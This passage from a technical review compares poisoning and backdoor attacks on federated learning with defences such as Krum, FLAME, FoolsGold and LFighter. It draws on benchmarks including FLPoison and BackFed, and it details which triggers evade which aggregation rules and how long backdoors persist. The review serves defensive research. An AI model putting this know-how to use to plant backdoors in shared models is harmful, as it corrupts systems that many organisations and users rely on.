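Zhang and colleagues used their benchmark, FLPoison, to compare far more rules than most of the experiments so far, which covered only a few. The benchmark also tests backdoors, which the theorems about plain averaging don't cover. Flipped labels mostly failed, but triggers mostly succeeded. Rules that compare clients' whole updates did best against triggers, while rules that only limit the size of updates hardly helped.

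### The benchmark

FLPoison tests 17 defences against 15 attacks on two image datasets, with two training methods and with data spread evenly or unevenly across clients, which makes 2,040 combinations. A small network is trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the much larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's photographs. Clients send an update after every step in single-step training, and after several steps in multi-step training, as in ordinary federated learning. All clients take part in every round with equal weight. The settings include federations of 50 clients and of 20, with four malicious clients among the 20, which is closer to a consortium of companies than to a phone network.

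Eight of the attacks manipulate updates to lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues group the other seven as data poisoning, but only two of those can be carried out by changing data alone: class-to-class label flipping and BadNets, which puts the same trigger on every poisoned image. The other five also interfere with training or scale up the updates. For the trigger attacks, malicious clients poison 20 of the 64 images in each batch, which is a high proportion.

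### Why the trigger beat the flip

Averaged over all the rules, label flipping succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time on MNIST and 9.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, while the fixed trigger succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time on MNIST and 74.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. Both attacks were hard to notice from clean accuracy. On MNIST it averaged 91.5 per cent under flipping and 94.2 per cent under the trigger, and on CIFAR-10 it averaged about 70 per cent under both.

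The gap fits the majority argument from the sketch experiment. With four malicious clients in 20 and evenly spread data, at most a fifth of the source-class examples are mislabelled. The honest clients' correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, but they do not counteract the trigger in the same way.

The honest and poisoned updates that Jebreel and colleagues compared pointed in almost the same direction and differed in length by less than 0.01 per cent. But in the parameters that feed the cat and dog scores, the poisoned update was 2.8 times as long. The effect of a label flip is therefore concentrated in a few parameters that honest clients are training on the same kinds of pictures. A trigger also has to change the scores, but it can do so through features that ordinary pictures rarely activate.

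Some of the 9.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 is probably ordinary error. Without an attack, accuracy on that dataset averaged 71.2 per cent across the rules. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 3 per cent of the images in each other class would be misclassified as the target class.

Uneven data had no consistent effect on label-flipping. Under single-step training, it raised the average success rate on MNIST from 21.1 to 39.2 per cent but lowered the rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.2 to 7.4 per cent. The effect may depend on which clients happened to hold the source class, as it did in the sketch experiment.

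The fixed trigger also beat all five more elaborate attacks on both datasets. On MNIST, the next best attack reached 59.7 per cent, and a trigger split among several clients reached 39.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed trigger's simplicity, since the elaborate attacks have settings that need adjusting for each dataset. In this comparison, an attacker who controlled only data was therefore at no disadvantage from not controlling the software.

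### Rule by rule

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposed FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar to each other. *FLAME* (2021) proposed a defence of the same name that discards updates pointing in unusual directions, clips the rest and adds random noise to the model.

The table gives averages, in per cent, over the seven attacks, both training methods, and even and uneven data.

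| Rule | MNIST: attack success | MNIST: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.7 | 89.6 | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Norm clipping | 75.6 | 91.5 | 54.5 | 70.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2 | 89.0 | 62.2 | 69.8 |
| FoolsGold | 47.9 | 49.9 | failed to run | failed to run |
| Median | 42.4 | 90.1 | 54.5 | 73.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5 | 92.7 | 8.6 | 68.0 |
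| Krum | 29.1 | 88.4 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
| FLAME | 22.2 | 95.3 | 17.9 | 67.8 |
| FLTrust | 18.8 | 94.2 | 46.3 | 71.3 |

These figures are a poor guide to how a rule handles pure data poisoning, because five of the seven attacks also manipulate training or updates. Zhang and colleagues don't report each rule's results separately for each attack. FLTrust's 18.8 per cent on MNIST could mean that one attack always succeeded and the other six succeeded about 5 per cent of the time.

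The averages probably understate the danger from a fixed trigger. On MNIST, the seven attacks averaged about 50 per cent success over all the rules, 23 points less than the fixed trigger alone. On CIFAR-10, the seven attacks averaged 8.6 per cent under multi-Krum. Their success rates therefore add up to about 60, so the fixed trigger's rate was at most about 60 per cent, compared with 74.2 over all the rules.

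The share of malicious clients also affects attack success. In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. The success of three backdoor attacks, including the fixed trigger, rose by 4 to 37 points, while clean accuracy hardly changed. FLAME resisted these attacks best. In *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) tested nine robust aggregation rules and found that attackers can also regain success by adapting to the defence.

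### Limiting size, and treating parameters separately

Norm clipping improved on plain averaging by only about one point on MNIST. A client that trains on triggered images with the genuine software sends an update of fairly ordinary length, so clipping changes it little. Centred clipping (74.1 per cent) and CRFL, which clips and adds noise (76.0 per cent), did little better. Clipping did well in the phone experiments, but those measured only the loss of overall accuracy.

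When honest clients agree, the trimmed mean can block a trigger as the median does, but only if the server drops enough values from each end to account for all the attackers. Suppose 16 honest clients send 0 for some parameter and four malicious ones send 0.3, which makes the plain average 0.06. A trimmed mean that drops four values from each end returns 0. If it drops only two from each end, two malicious values remain and the result is about 0.04.

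If the honest clients' values are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the malicious 0.3s no longer stand out. The average is still 0.06, but the median moves from 0 to 0.25 because the four malicious values are all near the middle. The trimmed mean discards eight honest values and keeps all four malicious ones, which raises their share of the weight from a fifth to a third.

In the benchmark, the median did well on MNIST with even data and single-step training, where attacks succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 77.7 per cent under plain averaging. With multi-step training, the median's figure rose to 59.4 per cent, probably because several local steps let the honest clients' models drift apart, which makes the trigger harder to remove.

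### Discarding whole updates

Krum and multi-Krum can exclude a malicious client's entire update, so even its normal-looking parameters have no effect. On MNIST with even data and single-step training, both kept average attack success just below 12 per cent. Bulyan, which uses Krum to select updates and then averages the values closest to the median for each parameter, kept it to 10.6 per cent.

Although most of the training pictures are clean, putting a trigger on nearly a third of every batch, and the target label on all of those images, changes the update a lot. According to *FLAME*, a large share of poisoned data turns a model further away from the honest ones. An attacker who used fewer triggered images would probably get past Krum more often, but with a weaker backdoor.

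Bucketing, which averages small groups of updates before applying a robust rule, did worse than the plain average on MNIST, with an attack success rate of 81.2 per cent and a clean accuracy of 48.4 per cent. Accuracy was also low on evenly spread data, so the settings may have suited the rule badly.

### How FLAME works

FLAME combines three defences, so that each can deal with what the others miss. In every round, the server does the following:

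1. It measures the angle between every pair of clients' models.
2. It looks for one cluster of models with similar directions that contains more than half of the clients, and discards every model outside it.
3. It measures how far every client's model has moved from the previous shared model, including those it has discarded, and takes the median distance, $S$.
4. It shrinks any remaining change that is longer than $S$ to length $S$, then averages the results with equal weights.
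5. It adds random noise to every parameter of the averaged model, with a standard deviation proportional to $S$.

FLAME requires a majority cluster and treats every client outside it as an outlier, however many groups those clients form. This handles attackers who plant several different backdoors at once, whereas a rule that always sorts clients into two groups could put some of the malicious clients with the honest ones. Both the clustering and the clipping limit need an honest majority, which for clipping ensures that the median distance can't exceed the largest honest one.

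The noise is meant to remove whatever backdoor remains. Noise alone can do this, but it makes the model much less accurate. *FLAME* tested the defence on network traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. With noise alone, removing the backdoor completely required a noise level of 0.10, which reduced clean accuracy to 54.2 per cent. After clustering, a level of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 80.5 per cent. With clipping as well, accuracy was 100 per cent. Clustering probably removed most of the backdoor, because the backdoor was already gone at the lowest noise level once the server had clustered the clients.

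The paper's proof that enough noise removes backdoors covers only linear models, and its evidence for deep networks is experimental. In the paper's tests, FLAME stopped an attack that scales up its updates. The attack's success rate fell from 81.9 per cent to zero on CIFAR-10, and from 100 per cent to zero on Reddit posts and on the network traffic. FLAME's averages in FLPoison, 17.9 and 22.2 per cent, are worse but still among the best.

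### FoolsGold and clients that look too alike

FoolsGold treats similarity between clients as a sign of attack, whereas FLAME flags clients that differ from the majority. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to counter sybils, which are multiple accounts controlled by one attacker. Sybils with the same goal send similar updates, while honest clients' updates vary because their data differ. The rule can therefore work even when sybils outnumber honest clients.

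The server keeps a running total of each client's updates. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine of the angle between their totals in the network's last layer, giving more weight to the parameters that matter most for predictions. Suppose two sybils have a cosine of 0.95 with each other, and an honest client has a cosine of 0.2 with each sybil.

The server then reduces some of these similarities to protect honest clients who happen to resemble a sybil. The honest client's highest similarity is 0.2 and a sybil's is 0.95, so the server multiplies the honest client's 0.2 by 0.2/0.95, which gives 0.04. Each client's score is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity: 0.96 for the honest client and 0.05 for each sybil. Next, the server divides all the scores by the largest, so that at least one client scores 1. The last step pushes scores towards the extremes:

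$$\alpha \leftarrow \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5$$

It sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1, so with this formula a score below about 0.38 becomes 0 and a score above about 0.62 becomes 1. The sybils get no weight and the honest client keeps its full weight. A lone attacker with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to every other client would also keep full weight.

Fung and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten honest clients, each holding MNIST images of a different digit, and attackers who relabelled ones as sevens. Under ordinary averaging, one attacker made the model read 35.9 per cent of ones as sevens, and two attackers raised this to 96.2 per cent. Only one honest client had any ones, so one attacker matched its influence and two had more. Two clients out of 12 were therefore enough to cross the one-half threshold.

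FoolsGold largely prevented the same flip even with 990 sybils against the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum failed once sybils made up more than a third of the federation, even though the server had the exact number of sybils. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with another defence.

FoolsGold did much worse in later tests. When Jebreel and colleagues divided MNIST evenly among 100 clients, label flipping succeeded against it almost every time once there were any attackers. The honest clients' updates were so similar that FoolsGold penalised them. Fung and colleagues had also tested evenly divided data, but found attack success rates below 1 per cent. Their clients trained on one small random batch at a time, which probably made honest updates more varied.

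In FLPoison, FoolsGold stopped more attacks on uneven data, as expected from its design. Average attack success on MNIST was 67.2 per cent on even data and 28.6 per cent on uneven data. But clean accuracy was 56.1 and 43.6 per cent respectively, so some of that apparent protection came from a model that hardly worked. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to settings that don't carry over from one dataset to another.

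### The cost of uneven data

The rules that discard whole updates degrade most when clients' data differ. The table averages the results for single-step and multi-step training, in per cent.

| Rule | MNIST attack success, even data | MNIST attack success, uneven data | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy, even data | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.3 | 69.1 | 66.2 | 62.3 |
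| Median | 40.3 | 44.5 | 75.6 | 71.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 15.4 | 49.5 | 74.1 | 62.0 |
| Krum | 15.9 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 49.9 |
| FLAME | 9.1 | 35.3 | 75.3 | 60.3 |
| FLTrust | 20.6 | 17.1 | 73.9 | 68.7 |

On MNIST, uneven data roughly tripled attack success under Krum and multi-Krum and almost quadrupled it under FLAME. On CIFAR-10, Krum avoided the backdoor, keeping attack success at about 10 per cent, but it lost 24 points of clean accuracy, which left the model wrong half the time.

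FLTrust did no worse on uneven MNIST data because it compares each client with the server's clean dataset instead of with other clients. That dataset came from the same distribution as the training data, which helps the defence but may be hard to arrange in practice. FLTrust was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the average attack success rate was 46.3 per cent. As in the sketch experiment, it may have reduced the malicious clients' weight without excluding them.

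Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and multi-Krum against data poisoning. Their results support that advice for fixed triggers at this dose when data is evenly spread, but not for flipped labels, which are a small part of the average and which Krum may be poorly suited to detecting.

### LFighter, a defence for flipped labels

*LFighter* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence made specifically for label flipping. The defence examines only the last layer of each update, where the effect of a flip is clearest.

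For each class, the server adds up the lengths of all the clients' gradients for the parameters that feed that class's score. During training, these gradients shrink for most classes because the clients agree on the labels. They stay large for the source and target classes of a flip, where honest and malicious clients push in opposite directions. The server takes the two classes with the largest totals as the suspected source and target, so it doesn't need to know in advance which classes are under attack.

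It then sorts the clients into two groups according to their gradients for those two classes and scores each group. To compute the score, it finds each client's largest angle to any other member of its group, averages these angles over the group, and multiplies the result by the group's share of all clients. A group therefore scores lower if it is smaller or more tightly packed. If 14 honest clients have an average of 80 degrees and six malicious ones have an average of 30, the scores are 56 and 9. The server discards the group with the lower score and averages the rest.

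If each client holds only one class, two groups aren't enough, so the server uses the gradients to decide how many clusters to form. If two clusters have their largest gradient in the same class, it treats the smaller one as malicious. It also discards clients that fit no cluster, so it can catch a single attacker.

Jebreel and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with up to half of the clients malicious. On evenly spread MNIST, most rules, including plain averaging, coped with up to 40 per cent malicious clients. The rules differed more on CIFAR-10, because the flip is hard to detect among ResNet-18's 11 million parameters when a rule compares whole updates. The next table gives the standard deviation of the accuracy on dogs during training, divided by its mean, when attackers relabelled dogs as cats and the data was evenly spread. Lower figures mean more stable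 accuracy.

| Malicious clients | Plain average | Median | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 6.33 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

With 40 per cent of clients malicious, LFighter kept accuracy on dogs almost as steady as it was without an attack. Multi-Krum did far worse than plain averaging, even though FLPoison ranks it best on the same dataset and type of network. Most of this difference comes from the attacks, since FLPoison's average mainly reflects backdoors, and flipping a label changes much less of the update than adding many triggered images.

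In Peng and colleagues' tests, LFighter was less accurate than plain averaging on skewed data when nobody flipped labels. The two-group version always discards one of its groups, even if every client is honest, which would explain at least part of the drop in accuracy.

LFighter is not claimed to stop triggers. Because it looks for one source class and one target class, it could also miss an attacker who flips several classes at once. Ma, Zhao and Tian (2025) address that case in *A defense method against multi-label poisoning attacks in federated learning*, also by clustering gradients from the output layer. They report better accuracy than existing defences on two image datasets and two network traffic datasets.

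Another recent rule groups clients by their loss. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) tested it against label flipping severe enough to cut plain averaging's accuracy on MNIST from 98.4 to 36.7 per cent. The trimmed mean reached 34.7 per cent and the median 41.3, while loss-based clustering stayed at 98.4. On CIFAR-10, loss-based clustering reached 64.9 per cent and the other three rules between 31 and 34. The large drop under plain averaging suggests that wrong labels outweighed correct ones, in which case there was no honest majority, which the median and trimmed mean both need.

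## Trigger attacks retested under deployment conditions

Fixed triggers succeeded about three quarters of the time in FLPoison, but every client took part in every round. In a large deployment, the server picks clients at random, so an attacker contributes to only some rounds. The attacker may also eventually lose all the compromised clients. Researchers disagree about whether very simple defences are enough, and several recent studies have retested trigger attacks under conditions closer to those of a large deployment.

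### Clipping, rare inputs and split triggers

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, found that clipping each update to a maximum length and adding weak random noise contained the backdoors they tested, with little harm to ordinary accuracy. The attackers scaled up their updates so that a few clients could outweigh the rest. Clipping cancels this scaling, which attackers can only do if they control the training software.

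*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) builds a backdoor from rare inputs. The attacker collects real but unusual examples and gives them a wrong label, for instance photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". Few honest clients hold such pictures, so few correct labels counteract the wrong ones. This basic version requires only access to data. The stronger versions also require control of the client's software, because they keep the malicious update close to the shared model and sometimes scale it as well. The backdoor acts whenever someone submits a photograph of that kind, so nobody has to add a pattern to the model's inputs later.

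*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits one trigger among several clients. Each malicious client adds a different piece of the pattern to its training images, and the attacker uses the whole pattern after training. This too only requires changing the training data. But in the main image experiments, all the attackers took part in every attacked round, which clients cannot arrange because the server selects them. The paper also tests a version in which each attacker contributes once and scales its update, which makes it model poisoning.

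### The conditions in BackFed

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested all three kinds of trigger in the same way. The figures below are from the July 2025 version of the benchmark, which its developers have since revised for the ICLR 2026 conference.

The attacker controls 10 per cent of the clients, far more than the phone studies considered realistic. The CIFAR-10 photographs are split among 100 clients, and the server draws ten at random each round, so on average one is malicious, though about a third of rounds have none. The FEMNIST handwritten characters are split among 3,550 clients, one for each writer, and the server draws 30 each round. The attack begins once the model is well trained (after 2,000 rounds for CIFAR-10) and lasts 300 rounds. Training then continues for another 300 rounds without it.

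Dao and colleagues give the attacker full control of training on the malicious clients, not just their data, but the attacker makes little use of that control for the three triggers compared here. A malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 pictures in each batch and otherwise trains normally, so an attacker who could change only the data would get nearly the same result by poisoning 31 per cent of the client's pictures before training.

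The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. RLR (robust learning rate) reverses the step for any parameter where too few clients agree on the direction.

| Rule | CIFAR-10: fixed | CIFAR-10: split | CIFAR-10: rare input | FEMNIST: fixed | FEMNIST: split | FEMNIST: rare input |
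|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 65.2 | 0.2 | 91.6 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 66.9 | 0.2 | 93.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 26.4 | 0.2 | 88.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 85.6 | 0.1 | 93.0 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 96.5 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 95.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 96.5 |
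| RLR | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Under random selection and plain averaging, fixed triggers still succeeded around 60 per cent of the time, with an average of one malicious client in ten.

Krum stopped the fixed and split triggers but not rare inputs on FEMNIST. A related result from Dao and colleagues suggests why. They set multi-Krum to discard exactly as many updates as there were malicious clients in each round. On CIFAR-10, it caught 83 per cent of the clients with a fixed trigger. On FEMNIST, it caught only 26 per cent of them and 2 per cent of those with rare inputs, while choosing at random would have caught about 10 per cent. The updates from clients with rare inputs were therefore closer to the other updates than those from honest clients were, and Krum, which keeps the most central update, would often have chosen one of them.

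RLR has the lowest numbers on FEMNIST, but it may owe them partly to a poor model. When Dao and colleagues trained from scratch with no attacker, RLR reached an accuracy of 27.9 per cent, against 74.8 for plain averaging. FoolsGold reached 10.2 and the median 54.1. Krum's 68.2 and norm clipping's 73.3 were much more usable. (The attack tests start from a model trained by plain averaging, so the damage there was probably smaller.)

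FLAME, which was among the best defences in FLPoison, made things worse here. The fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 succeeded 84.2 per cent of the time under FLAME. FLAME removed only 11.5 per cent of the malicious updates, and only 4.1 per cent of the updates it discarded were malicious. These rates imply that it discarded about four of the ten updates in a round, nearly all of them honest, which raises the attackers' share of the remaining updates from roughly 15 to 23 per cent.

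### Clipping stops scaled updates, not triggered data

The results in the norm clipping row seem to contradict those of Sun and colleagues. Clipping lowered the fixed trigger's success rate by nine points on CIFAR-10 but did not lower it on FEMNIST, and it had no effect on rare-input attacks.

A second experiment in *BackFed* resolves most of this. All malicious clients took part in only one round and scaled their updates to overwrite the shared model. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6 per cent on handwritten characters. Clipping cut those rates to 0.0 and 0.5 per cent. The trimmed mean cut them to 0.8 and 0.5 per cent, although it had failed against the unscaled fixed trigger.

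Sun and colleagues were therefore right that clipping stops attackers who scale their updates, but it does little against an attacker who can only poison data and makes up for each update's weaker effect by contributing repeatedly. The 2019 defence also added weak noise, for which Dao and colleagues give no separate result. In FLPoison, clipping with noise did hardly better than plain averaging.

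Krum did the opposite on CIFAR-10, blocking the unscaled trigger but letting the scaled attack succeed 75.8 per cent of the time. Dao and colleagues explain that scaled updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum selects updates by how close they are to their neighbours.

### What splitting the trigger contributes

Dao and colleagues found the split trigger weaker than the fixed one on both datasets, which contradicts Xie and colleagues' result. They attribute this to the server picking clients at random, so that attackers holding different pieces of the trigger rarely train in the same round and their updates no longer reinforce each other. When they forced the attackers to take part together, as in the original experiments, the split trigger became stronger and lasted longer.

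The size of the pieces may also matter. The whole trigger had the same number of pixels in both attacks, 16 for FEMNIST. If four clients split those pixels evenly, each poisoned character has only four altered pixels, which could be too few for the model to learn from.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, object that the original comparison changed the number of attackers as well as splitting the trigger. Xie and colleagues compared several attackers, each holding a piece of the trigger, with a single attacker holding all of it. Lian and colleagues examined nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found that none had tried the obvious control of giving the same attackers the whole trigger.

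The retest used 875 paired training runs. Adding attackers raised attack success in all 30 settings, by between 7.5 and 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions were equally well tuned. Most of the reported advantage of splitting the trigger therefore came from having more attackers.

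Splitting the trigger did help when its pieces were moved to the four corners of the picture, but not when they were close together, as in the original attack. With the pieces in the corners, the split trigger beat the complete one on CIFAR-10, a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and road signs, by up to 18.5 points after 100 rounds without an attack.

In these runs, single pieces of the trigger also worked on their own, although the usual description of the attack is that the pieces do nothing until they are combined. The best single piece typically achieved 86 per cent of the full trigger's success rate in models trained on pieces, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the whole trigger. A split attack thus plants several small backdoors, which a defender who tests only the full pattern could miss. These results are for image patches and mostly for plain averaging, although the aggregation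 defences that Lian and colleagues tried filtered split and complete triggers about equally well.

### How long a backdoor lasts

An attacker may lose access to the compromised clients, or a company may clean them up without knowing that the model is already affected. Lian and colleagues found that twelve of the nineteen studies never measured whether the attack still works after that. Results from the other seven vary a lot. One attack gives 14 clients overlapping combinations of trigger pieces. After 120 clean rounds, it still succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time on digits, 79.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 57.8 per cent on road signs.

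Dao and colleagues count how many rounds success stays above 50 per cent after the attack, up to a maximum of about 300. The split trigger is not in the table because it lasted ten rounds at most.

| Rule | CIFAR-10: fixed | CIFAR-10: rare input | FEMNIST: fixed | FEMNIST: rare input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 263 | 0 | 48 | 198 |
| Norm clipping | 127 | 0 | 51 | 184 |
| Median | 6 | 26 | 0 | 50 |
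| Trimmed mean | 20 | 15 | 49 | 36 |
| RFA | 70 | 39 | 156 | 139 |
| FoolsGold | 30 | 2 | 130 | 86 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 132 |
| RLR | 97 | 133 | 0 | 0 |

Under plain averaging and clipping, the attack on rare CIFAR-10 inputs barely reached 50 per cent success while it was running, so the zeros in those cases don't show that the model forgot it quickly.

Dao and colleagues say that backdoors triggered by rare inputs generally persist longer than those triggered by a fixed pattern, because rare inputs share features with real objects, whereas the model has to memorise an arbitrary patch. The FEMNIST results under plain averaging support this, but the CIFAR-10 results can't be used to test it. Honest training erodes a patch backdoor only as a side effect of changing parameters that the backdoor uses.

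The server's learning rate, the fraction of the combined update it applies each round, affects how quickly a backdoor forms and how long it lasts after the attack stops. In tests with the fixed trigger and plain averaging, the backdoor formed and faded faster at a high rate. At a rate of 0.1, it formed more slowly but lasted much longer. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate of 0.4 to 0.6.

That finding casts some doubt on their comparison of rules. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging (82.6 against 58.2 per cent) but lasted for far fewer rounds (20 against 263), as a higher learning rate would cause. They set the rate to 0.1 for the defences that have such a setting. If plain averaging used 0.1 and the trimmed mean applied its result in full, the rate could explain much of the difference between the two rules.

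### Errors in the original attack code

Software errors inflated some earlier results. Dao and colleagues checked the published code of several attacks and found that the most common error was adding the trigger at the wrong point. The software rescales a picture's pixel values before a network sees it, and a real attacker has to add the trigger before that step. Most of the attack code added it afterwards, when the trigger can take values that no real picture would produce.

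They describe three other problems:

- A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger against the current model, allowed pixel values between −2 and 2 where the valid range was 0 to 1. Correcting this weakened the attack significantly.
- The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, contained a faulty version of a defence called DeepSight. The fault made DeepSight much worse at spotting malicious updates.
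- Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes, used the same poisoned examples for training and for testing.

All three attacks use more than data access, so the corrections mostly lower estimates of what a stronger attacker can do. The exception is the misplaced trigger, which can also make the simplest attack look more effective than it is. Dao and colleagues warn that their own code may also contain errors.

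The optimised attacks remained strong even in BackFed. A3FL succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, and IBA, which trains a separate network to generate its triggers, reached 100 per cent under both plain averaging and Krum. But both attacks need the model's current parameters, and IBA also requires malicious clients to keep training their trigger generator until it works well enough. The abstract of the 2026 version of *BackFed* adds that most backdoor attacks take so much computing time that a server could shut them out by enforcing a deadline. A deadline would not shut out a client that only holds poisoned pictures, because it takes no longer than an honest one.

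### Why success in the final round misleads

Chen and colleagues built a test framework called TFLlib around stricter limits on the attacker. Malicious clients make up 1 to 10 per cent of all clients, and the server picks participants at random. The attackers cannot scale their updates or see those of honest clients. Devices also differ in speed, some lose their connection before uploading, and the data is uneven. The server uses plain averaging with no defence, as most industrial platforms do.

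Suppose the server randomly draws ten of 100 clients each round, and an attack needs at least four of those ten to be malicious. To meet that requirement in 99 per cent of rounds, the attacker must control about 70 of the 100 clients. Papers that place four malicious clients in every round assume the attacker can meet it without controlling that many.

Chen and colleagues ran six backdoor attacks on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of records. Several attacks succeeded on almost every dataset under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended heavily on the dataset. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the split trigger, Neurotoxin and model replacement (which normally relies on scaling) all had low success, while the rare-input attack stayed effective. Model replacement also largely failed on the shopping records in Purchase100. Several attacks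 still did well on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets.

Adding malicious clients didn't always make the attack more effective. On Purchase100, the split trigger worked very well at one share of malicious clients and much worse at others. At the share where it worked best, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs also collapsed, so the operator would have noticed.

Most attack papers report the success rate in the last round of training. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a poor measure because the rate can swing widely from round to round. If it alternates between 20 and 90 per cent, the attack averages 55 per cent but would be reported as 90 if training ended on a high round. They instead report the mean and standard deviation of the success rate over the last tenth of training, and accuracy on ordinary inputs over the same rounds.

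Even an average success rate can overstate a defence if it covers only the end of the attack. In BackFed, rare inputs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.8 per cent success against RLR over the last 30 rounds of the attack. However, success reached 100 per cent at some point in the run and was above 50 per cent for 133 rounds after the attack ended.

### Masks and sunglasses

Most of these experiments use an artificial patch as the trigger. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, used masks and sunglasses instead, and found that the colour of these items alone affects how well the attack works.

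The model sorts photographs of celebrities by hair colour. Two of the ten clients are malicious. Each malicious client holds 1,000 pictures, including 300 that show someone wearing the accessory and are labelled with the wrong hair colour. An image-editing model added the accessories, so the same faces appear with both black and white versions of them. The table gives success rates for ordinary training, where an attacker would only need to alter the data.

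| Accessory | Attack | Black accessory | White accessory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black hair classified as blond | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Mask | Blond hair classified as black | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Sunglasses | Black hair classified as blond | 87.9% | 94.1% |
| Sunglasses | Blond hair classified as black | 96.6% | 93.0% |

The colour closer to the target class had a higher success rate every time, by 3.6 to 8.6 points. The first row is the least certain, because success with the black mask had a standard deviation of 11.1 points between runs. The pattern probably arises because pale areas already count slightly towards "blond" and dark ones towards "black", so the poisoned examples only have to strengthen an association that the model has begun to learn from clean data.

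The pattern held when the attackers also changed their training objective and the server used a defence. The gaps then ranged from 2.8 to 14.3 points, though the largest again came from a very unstable set of runs. An attacker can choose the colour without access to the model, so a benchmark that tests one arbitrary patch may underestimate what an attacker can do with data access alone.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) tested natural triggers with a modified training objective, which does require control of the software. The attack's success rate rose steadily as the malicious share of clients grew from 10 to 40 per cent, reaching 100 per cent at the highest share under plain averaging, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum. Malicious clients took longer to train than honest ones (1.57 seconds against 0.58 in one setting), so they would need faster hardware to avoid standing out.

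### When the server cannot see individual updates

Most robust aggregation rules don't work with secure aggregation, which hides each client's update from the server because an update can reveal information about the client's data.

In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, and the secret numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C. A sends 1.0 + 50 + 20 = 71, B sends 1.1 − 50 + 70 = 21.1, and C sends 9.0 − 20 − 70 = −81. The secret numbers cancel in the total, which is 11.1, so the server can compute the correct average of 3.7. But it can't tell that one client's update was 9.0. The median of the masked values is 21.1, which is unrelated to the true median of 1.1.

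The trimmed mean, Krum, FLAME, FoolsGold and FLTrust fail for the same reason. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* that secure multi-party computation hides each client's update from the server by design.

Clipping is still possible if the client's software does it before masking the update. An attacker who controls the software could skip that step, unless the protocol requires a cryptographic proof of the update's length. An attacker who controls only data can't skip it, but clipping achieved little against this kind of attacker in BackFed. The server could also securely sum the updates from small groups of clients and apply a robust rule to the group totals, much as in bucketing. Larger groups protect privacy better, but they also hide a poisoned update among more honest ones.

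Another option is to look for the trigger after training. Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, propose a defence for a system in which updates stay encrypted. They report that it detected every poisoned image even when the backdoor succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list, four support secure aggregation, which protects privacy, and two include a robust rule such as Krum, which screens updates. Only IBM's offers both, and four offer neither. Even when a platform offers both, a server can't run ordinary Krum on updates that secure aggregation has masked.

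### Language models

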